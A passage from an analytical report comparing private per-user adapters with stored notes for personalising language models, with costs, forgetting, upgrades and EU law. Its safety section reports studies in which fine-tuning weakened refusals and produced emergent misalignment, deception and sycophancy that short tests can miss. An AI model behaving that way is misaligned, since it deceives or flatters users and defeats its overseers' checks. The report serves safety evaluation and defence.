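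LINEUP therefore has a large shared part and a tiny private one. The shared part is a bank of 32 small weight changes, or factors, trained on many people. The user's history selects a group of candidates from the bank, the current question helps choose and weight four of them, and the system adds the mixture to the model's weights:

D = Σₖ wₖFₖ

Here Fₖ is a shared factor and wₖ is its weight for this user and this question. The private part is a code *c* of eight numbers, which adjusts the model's intermediate results:

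h′ = h + aVc

where *h* is the list of numbers the model has computed for a token at some layer, V is a shared matrix that turns the eight numbers into a correction of the right size, and *a* determines which tokens get it. When a new user arrives, the system estimates *c* from her history and then trains it briefly on examples from that history. It trains nothing else. OPPU, by comparison, trains 4.19 million numbers for her.

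The eight numbers come from one person's data, persist, and serve only her, so they count as a per-user weight update under a generous definition of "weight". But they add little accuracy. On film tags, LINEUP scored 63.4% without this eight-number code, 63.9% with an estimated code, and 64.5% after training the code. The shared factors therefore account for 16.4 of the 17.5 points that LINEUP gained over the plain shared model. Even without training on the individual, LINEUP did better than OPPU, which scored 61.9%. Picking the candidate factors at random instead of from the user's history lowered LINEUP's score to 49.7%, so knowing the user matters a great deal, though training on her separately mattered much less.

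The method also needs little history. With one past article per user it sorted 80.6% of news articles correctly, against 79.3% for OPPU.

These results cover a narrow kind of personalisation. Most of the tasks had about 100 target users, the base model dates from 2023, and the system learned each task separately. Nobody has shown that one code could cover both a person's film tags and her emails. ROUGE also measures overlap with the words the user wrote, though she might have liked a different headline just as well.

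### Adapters made without training, and a second comparison

P2P, one of the methods in the table, generates an adapter from a user's profile and history without training on that user, so a new user would get one almost immediately. In Sui and colleagues' tests, the generated adapters did worse than OPPU's on every task except categorizing news.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a rather different ranking in *Beyond Retrieval* with Llama 3.1, a newer 8-billion-weight model. They also tested written profiles in the prompt, which are closer to what ChatGPT and Claude do. The table gives the best result for each kind of prompt.

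| Task and measure | Shared model | Retrieval | Written profile | Private adapter (OPPU) | Generated adapter (P2P) | TAP-PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, % right | 64.2 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| Film tags, % right | 59.5 | 59.8 | 59.6 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 75.1 |
| News categories, % right | 78.9 | 80.3 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 80.3 | 83.8 |
| Star ratings, average error | 0.286 | 0.375 | 0.304 | 0.218 | 0.201 | 0.170 |
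| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 51.2 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 53.8 |

Here the private adapter clearly beat both kinds of prompt only on film tags and ratings, and it tied or lost on the other four tasks. The generated adapters beat it on four of the six tasks. Combining the methods was also risky, since adding retrieval to OPPU cut its accuracy on film tags from 67.9% to 54.2%.

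TAP-PER, Cao and colleagues' method, puts learned numbers in front of the question where the other systems put text. Some of these numbers are specific to the user, and others depend on which of the user's past records suit the question. TAP-PER needs 1/130 as many private numbers as OPPU. Two research groups, working separately, have therefore both got their best results with a small private part and a large shared one. Each group reports that its own method scored best on every measure, but neither tested the other's method, so the exact margins deserve little weight.

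### A night's training against repeated summaries

LaMP has little to do with remembering earlier conversations. Dennis and colleagues, at the company i14 and the University of Melbourne, tested that kind of memory directly. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten conversations between a developer and an assistant, each 50,000 to 65,000 tokens long, and draw 1,146 questions from them. Most of the questions were about facts of the project, such as where it stores its settings. The rest were about the developer's preferences or the fixes for earlier mistakes.

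Dennis and colleagues compared two ways of carrying this knowledge forward. One was compaction, which coding assistants use when a conversation gets too long for the prompt. The assistant replaces the conversation with a summary a sixth as long. After each summary, they added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. They did this three times, then asked about the original conversation.

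The other was a private adapter. Claude listed the facts worth keeping from the original conversation and the three later ones, and wrote 20 short practice exchanges about each fact, or roughly 18,000 exchanges per project. Dennis and colleagues then trained a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on them in eight passes. At test time, the model received only the question.

| What the model had | Preferences | Fixes | Project facts | All questions |
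|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Summary after three rounds, plus new work | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Private adapter | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| The whole original conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

Most of the drop came from the first summary, which lowered the score from 90.1% to 43.2%. The adapters stayed between 80% and 82% as the conversations accumulated, and they scored higher on all ten projects.

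That is a big difference, but summaries of summaries are a weak baseline, and the adapter's training started from the full transcripts. The study had no condition in which the assistant could search the transcripts, as Claude and ChatGPT can, and none with Claude's list of facts in the prompt. The lists averaged about 920 entries, many of them duplicates. At 40 tokens per entry (a guess), a list would take up about 37,000 tokens. Including it in 20 requests a day would cost about $1 a month at the cached prices worked out earlier for Inkling 2 Small. Dennis and colleagues put the cost of their method at around $5 a night.

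Five dollars is also about 75 times the 6.6 cents calculated earlier for training a small model directly on a day's text. Training took 1.5 hours on an A100, or about $2 at the rental price Huynh gives, so most of the $5 apparently pays for the practice exchanges. A user with her own graphics card could avoid the rental, though training took 8.2 hours on an RTX 5090.

Other details of the study probably make the adapter look a little better than it is. Dennis and colleagues chose eight passes based on results on the test questions. Claude wrote the conversations, the training material and the questions, and graded the answers. The study didn't measure whether the adapters damaged the model's general abilities or its refusals.

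A service that used the standard rule, stopping each user's training when average loss on held-out text is lowest, would have stopped too soon. That loss was lowest after three passes and then rose steadily, but the answers kept improving until the eighth. A few words to which the model assigned very low probabilities had pulled the average up, while the median loss followed answer quality almost exactly.

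### What repeated updates damage

Each time a project grew, Dennis and colleagues trained a new adapter from scratch on everything so far. That avoids forgetting, but nightly training would take longer each time, and after a year each run would cover hundreds of conversations. The alternative is to keep training the same adapter on new material only.

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tested three models of about a billion weights each, small enough for a laptop. For each model, they trained one rank-8 adapter on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples per task: classifying central-bank statements, answering school science questions, and doing arithmetic. Gemma's average accuracy across the tasks fell from 52% after the first round to 32% after the third. Llama's fell from 54% to 49%, and Qwen's rose from 52%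 to 59%.

The arithmetic training made Gemma and Llama worse at arithmetic, by 24 and 26 points compared with the untouched models. Some of the training was therefore bad in itself, beyond any displacement of what the models had already learned. A provider running a million unattended jobs would have to catch such cases.

Paula and colleagues suggest measuring how far the model's predictions on a fixed set of test prompts have drifted from the base model's, which requires no labels from the user. Across 18 saved versions, accuracy tended to be lower when drift was higher (a correlation of −0.68), but the correlation was only −0.29 when they trained on the tasks in reverse order. High drift is therefore a reason to look closer at an update, but not a reliable reason to reject it.

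These tests used public tasks and tiny models, and did nothing to prevent forgetting. One person's requests probably vary less from month to month than the test tasks did, which included central banking and arithmetic. Self-distillation, described earlier, forgets much less. A provider also wouldn't want to prevent all forgetting. *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-Based Generative Recommender Systems* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that old preferences can make recommendations worse once someone's interests have changed. Its method ties each new adapter loosely to the previous version, so that the adapter can change as the user's interests do. With stored notes, the provider can just rewrite the one about Singapore.

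### Keeping an adapter through an upgrade

Notes also still work after the base model changes, while adapters generally don't. To measure what a phone's owner would lose, Chen, Ni and colleagues trained personal film-tagging adapters for 19 LaMP users and then replaced the base model with its successor. Falling back on the phone maker's general adapter lowered accuracy by 15.4 points on one upgrade and 12.1 on another. When the new model had the same structure as the old one, the personal adapter still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and the model got wrong 23% of the answers it had previously gotten right.

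Retraining on the user's labelled history fixed this, but the phone would have to keep that history permanently. Chen, Ni and colleagues instead use the old personal model as a teacher. For each stored film description, the old model produces a probability for each of the 15 tags, without using the user's own tags, and the phone records the results. The phone then unloads the old model, loads the new one, and trains a new adapter to match the recorded probabilities. The new adapter kept the earlier accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining with the real labels. On a OnePlus 15 phone, the process took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery, so it could run while the phone charged overnight.

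If the phone had kept no film descriptions either, using public or machine-written ones recovered much of the accuracy. A provider therefore may not need to store everyone's data to rebuild their adapters after an upgrade, which makes model retirement a smaller obstacle than it seemed for OpenAI's tuned models. The method did less well on free text, and for headlines, retraining on the user's own headlines still worked better.

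### Notes or weights

People who expect personalization to rely mostly on text memory argue that a user can read, correct and delete a note, which nobody can do with a single fact inside an adapter. They also argue that text already works well and is improving quickly. ChatGPT's scores rose by 15 to 23 points in a year. In the study by Dennis and colleagues, the model did better with the original conversation in its prompt than with an adapter. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the private adapter did no better than a prompt on four of six tasks.

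The practical argument for stored notes is a bit weaker than it sounds. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave things out and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete the saved note, the chat it came from, and any file or email that mentions it. An adapter can also be editable to some extent. With a pipeline like Dennis and colleagues', the user could delete a fact from the list and get an adapter trained without it the next morning. But then the provider has to store a readable list, which it could put in the prompt instead. If the provider deletes the list, the adapter still holds traces of what it learned, and the user can no longer check them.

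The case for per-user weights is strongest where people can't easily say what they want. The private adapter clearly beat prompts in both comparisons on only two tasks, film tagging and star ratings. Both depend on judgments that few people could write down as a note, such as where they draw the line between "dark comedy" and "violence", or how annoyed they have to be to give two stars. Bridgewater's researchers made a similar point about their investors' judgment.

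There is less evidence that skills need to be stored in weights. The closest thing to a skill that Dennis and colleagues tested was the fix for an earlier mistake, on which the adapter scored 74.6%, compared with 93.0% when the conversation was in the prompt. The adapter scored higher only on stated preferences, which are also the easiest thing to put in a note.

Mind Lab would leave facts to outside memory, so its position is close to that of people who favor stored notes. Its experiments with individual adapters are only indirect evidence of whether such adapters help people. *On the Scaling of PEFT* reports that simulated users with their own adapters behaved in more varied ways as a group than simulated users sharing one model. It also reports that a majority vote among 198 different adapters scored 48.7% on a mathematics contest, compared with 36.4% for a single adapter. Neither experiment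 tested whether a person got better answers from her own adapter.

Mind Lab also argues that small adapters become more useful as base models get stronger. In its example, a rank-8 adapter on a 32-billion-parameter model gained 20.6% of the available headroom on a mathematics test, while full training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 8.3%. Mind Lab concedes that this comparison changes both the model's size and the training method. But a stronger model also makes better use of its prompt. Sui and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may be poor at inferring someone's habits from a few examples. A current large model might infer them from 50 tagged films in its prompt, which would remove much of the private adapter's advantage, but none of these studies tested this.

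LINEUP suggests that unspoken habits do need trained weights, but mostly ones that many people can share, chosen by looking at the user's history. A provider with hundreds of millions of users is well placed to train those shared weights, and the private remainder might be a few numbers in an account record. Such a system would avoid nearly all the trouble of storing and loading separate adapters. It would also make it hard for outsiders to notice when a provider starts using per-user weights.

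A provider could settle the question by testing one strong recent model with a few hundred volunteers for several months. Some would get notes and search, the rest would get those plus a private adapter, and all would compare answers blind. The large assistant companies could easily run this test, and perhaps some have, but no results are public.

The measured benefits of private adapters are mixed so far, which is slight evidence against their becoming routine. Suppose results this mixed have a 50% chance of occurring if such updates are coming and a 65% chance if they aren't. A 20% estimate that they are coming would then fall to about 16%. The 50% and 65% are guesses, and they are close together because small models and narrow tasks could have produced mixed results in either case.

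## What safety checks does a customer's tuned model pass?

Before releasing a model, a developer tests how it responds to harmful requests. The results apply only to the weights the developer tested. Training on a customer's data changes those weights, so the model may then answer requests it used to refuse, even if nobody intended that. A business with one tuned model can rerun the tests, but a provider that retrained a million private adapters every night would have to test a million new versions each day.

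### Ordinary data can weaken refusals

Models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and later training can partly undo this. Researchers usually measure the damage by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it answers unsafely. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 32.2% to 39.9% after five families of models were trained on four ordinary tasks. In *NeST* (2026), the average across ten tuned models rose from 44.5% to 53.8%.

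Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training LoRA adapters on school arithmetic made two models substantially less safe, though harmful data did more damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which as few as 100 harmless examples caused a sharp rise in unsafe answers. Someone who makes 20 requests a day would produce 100 examples in five days.

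The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the test. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that tuned models sometimes respond to safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges score unreliably. Their conclusions about fine-tuning could change with the choice of benchmark or judge. An eight-point rise on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence on its own, but several groups using different models and tasks have found changes in the same direction.

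### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also make a model misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

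The effect didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent the examples seem to show, as well as from their content.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader test. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour they calculated

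shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is how often the original model misbehaves and r′ is how often the tuned one does. If the rate goes from 10% to 55%, the shift is 0.5, meaning that the model has become half as much worse as it could have. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, though part of the latter may reflect a general loss of ability. Larger models weren't consistently safer.

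When Domingues and colleagues trained on the same prompts with good answers, the shifts were close to zero. This is somewhat reassuring for personal updates, because one person's emails and requests would probably resemble the good answers more than the bad ones. The result is more reassuring than those from the studies of refusals, perhaps because the training was gentle (one pass at a low learning rate), or because an average over eight behaviours can hide a change in one.

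Sycophancy is a more realistic danger. A dataset of sycophantic answers produced an average shift of 0.33. If rewarding a private adapter for earning a user's thanks taught it to flatter her, it might also become harmful in other ways.

### What a short test misses

Most studies of emergent misalignment use a small set of questions, often the eight that Betley and colleagues selected. Domingues and colleagues found that this short test tracks the overall amount of change well, with a correlation of 0.84 across 104 adapters, but often misses which behaviours changed. Models trained on insecure code scored an average of zero on the test across the eight base models, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

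The way a question is asked also affects the answers. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in a programming format, including from models that had seemed aligned when asked ordinary questions. So a private adapter trained mostly on spreadsheets might pass a test written as casual chat but still give misaligned answers in the user's daily work.

### What providers check

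OpenAI described its checks in the guide to its RFT service. Software screened the customer's training and test data before the job began. After training, OpenAI tested the model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm instructions, illicit advice and sensitive data. It blocked any model that failed too many examples in a category, and told the customer which categories the model had failed. If a customer paused a job to try the partly trained model, OpenAI screened that version too.

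OpenAI didn't charge for the safety tests, and it told customers to run their own as well. Customers had good reason to, because none of the tests' 13 categories covers deception, the behaviour that shifted most on nine of the 13 datasets Domingues and colleagues used.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity filters can catch openly harmful training examples but not harmless ones that happen to weaken refusals. It proposes scoring each example by how much it is likely to damage safety. If these scores proved reliable on mixed personal data, a per-user service could use them to leave out the riskiest parts of a person's history.

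A hosted service for open-weight models has less control over the result. The table compares OpenAI's RFT service with a service like Tinker.

| Check | OpenAI's RFT service | Hosted service with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | OpenAI screened the full files first | Provider can screen the text it receives, but the customer may keep the grader |
| Tuned model before release | OpenAI tested it and could block it | Provider can test it; otherwise the customer must |
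| Use after release | OpenAI ran the model, so it could monitor requests | Provider can monitor only while it hosts the model |
| Withdrawal | OpenAI could switch the model off | Provider can't recall a downloaded copy |

A customer who downloads an adapter has to do any further monitoring and may also pass the model on. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small open-weight models on public hubs, and notes that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training.

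### Who is responsible under EU law?

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it and have a copyright policy, among other duties. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health or security. A company that changes someone else's model might become a provider itself.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require the modification to change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³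 for any other general-purpose model.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, but it also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original model had them. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission may revise the threshold.

One person's adapter falls far below the threshold. A standard estimate is

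training computation ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Inkling uses 41 billion parameters per token, and Thinking Machines Lab pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens. That took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the one-third threshold is about 3.7 × 10²⁴. The user in the earlier cost examples, whose adapter trains on 150,000 tokens a night, would use about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a night. That is one hundred-millionth of the threshold, so she would take about 274,000 years to reach it. The true gap is somewhat wider, because LoRA training skips some of the calculations for the frozen weights.

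A million such users would together pass the threshold in 100 nights. But each adapter is a separate change to the base model, so the Commission seems unlikely to add them up.

A start-up that trained private adapters on Inkling would therefore almost certainly not become the provider of a new general-purpose model. It could still have duties as the provider of the assistant built on that model. The guidelines don't cover liability under other laws.

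A developer that updates its own model for its own users is in a different position, because the European Commission treats any later training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI gave each ChatGPT user private weights, it would remain responsible for them, and its duty to assess systemic risk would continue through every update. But the Commission accepts that a provider may be able to develop some safeguards once and apply them to all its models.

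When a customer tunes a closed model through its developer's service, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. That would suggest the developer made it if the developer keeps the weights, as OpenAI did, and the customer made it if the customer can download them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. In some of them, it asked about outside safety evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. A developer with millions of private versions would find these questions harder to answer.

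### A million tests a night

Suppose a provider updates a million adapters every night and tests each one for ten minutes on one machine:

1,000,000 × 10 minutes = 10,000,000 minutes ≈ 167,000 machine-hours

Testing would need about 20,800 machines to finish within eight hours. Spread over a full day, it would need about 6,900, which is 15 times the 450 older GPUs that could train the adapters. At the $1.30 an hour that Huynh gives for an A100, testing would cost about $217,000 a night, or $6.50 per user per month, compared with 41 cents for training on the same hardware.

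Multi-adapter serving could cut the total to about 5,200 machine-hours if 32 adapters could share a machine without slowing one another down. The reduction would be smaller if one adapter's test already kept the GPU busy.

Ten minutes also isn't very long. The full test by Domingues and colleagues has 3,202 items and collects ten answers to each open-ended item, so it could require up to 32,000 answers. At 500 tokens each, generating them on Qwen3-8B would cost about $10 at Tinker's rates, compared with 6.6 cents for the nightly training. Judging them would cost extra.

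If a model passes all *n* independent questions in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. It takes about 100 questions with no failures to rule out a failure rate above 3%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. The result applies only to the kinds of question in the test.

False alarms matter less for per-user updates than they would for a business. If the test wrongly failed 1% of good updates, it would block 10,000 a night, far too many for people to review. But the provider could discard those updates and keep the previous night's adapters, and each affected user would lose only a day's learning. The provider would have to compare every new version with the base model rather than with the previous version. Otherwise an adapter could lose half a point on the safety test each night, pass every time, and be 15 points worse after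 a month.

### What could replace individual tests

Limiting adapter size isn't a sufficient safeguard. Domingues and colleagues cite work that produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. Which parts of the model the adapter modifies may matter more than its size. They suggest that Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed because its unusual design kept the adapter from modifying much of the model, though they didn't test this explanation.

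Restricting what the training can change looks more promising. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that carry broad misbehaviour. Removing those directions from the activity throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the weight changes instead only cut the rate to 26.6%. A provider could use the first method in every customer's training, but would first have to show that it works on personal data and doesn't block useful learning.

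Another option is to repair every adapter in the same way. The reusable safety adapter in *SafeGene* reduced unsafe answers from 39.9% to 28.4%, which is below the level before tuning, without reducing accuracy on the tasks. *NeST* locates the relevant parts of the base model once and then briefly retrains them in each tuned version, which cut unsafe answers from 53.8% to 0.8%. Because that rate is so low, it is important to check whether the repaired models also refuse harmless requests. The retraining would also add to the compute needed for every update.

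The compact designs in the previous section might be easier to test. With LINEUP, a provider could test the shared part thoroughly, try many combinations of the eight private numbers, and forbid values outside the range it had tested. Nobody appears to have shown that this would be enough.

Sampling works well for common faults. If a bug in the training program damaged 1% of adapters, testing 300 at random would take only 50 machine-hours and would find at least one bad adapter 95% of the time. But if only ten in a million adapters were dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. The provider could improve the odds by choosing adapters that had drifted far from the base model, although Paula and colleagues found drift to be an unreliable guide.

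Filters can cover the adapters that sampling misses. A separate model that checks requests and answers for dangerous content can work with any adapter, because it doesn't depend on the adapter's weights. It would be less useful against slightly dishonest advice, because each answer may look reasonable on its own.

If a problem got through, the provider could use version records like MinT's to find every adapter trained with the same faulty program and restore earlier copies. This would limit how long the harm lasts, but only if someone notices it. That is less likely when only one person uses the adapter.

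### Reading the checks as a signal

Automatic testing alone is a weak signal of per-user updates, because any company with thousands of tuning customers would want it. OpenAI tested customers' models automatically while selling to businesses. Such a company could also include the tests in its price, since even $10 of testing would have been a minor expense next to a $400 RFT job. But the same $10 test would cost 150 times as much as one person's nightly training.

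A safety test that cost a cent or less per version would be more informative, especially if the provider ran it after every update and automatically restored the old adapter if the new one failed. If such a system is twice as likely to appear when per-user updates are coming as when they aren't, seeing it would raise a 20% estimate that they are coming to 33%. The ratio is a guess. It isn't higher because software companies with a tuned model for each client would also want cheap tests.

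Manual approval and restricted access are evidence against per-user weight updates, since neither can work for millions of people. But OpenAI's and Microsoft's limits apply to training that customers design. A provider running per-user updates would choose the data, method and settings itself, so it might be comfortable with that training even if it distrusts customers' jobs.

If a provider stopped testing every version and published rules for testing a sample, that would be a clearer sign of per-user weight updates, because a provider with a few hundred corporate models could test them all.
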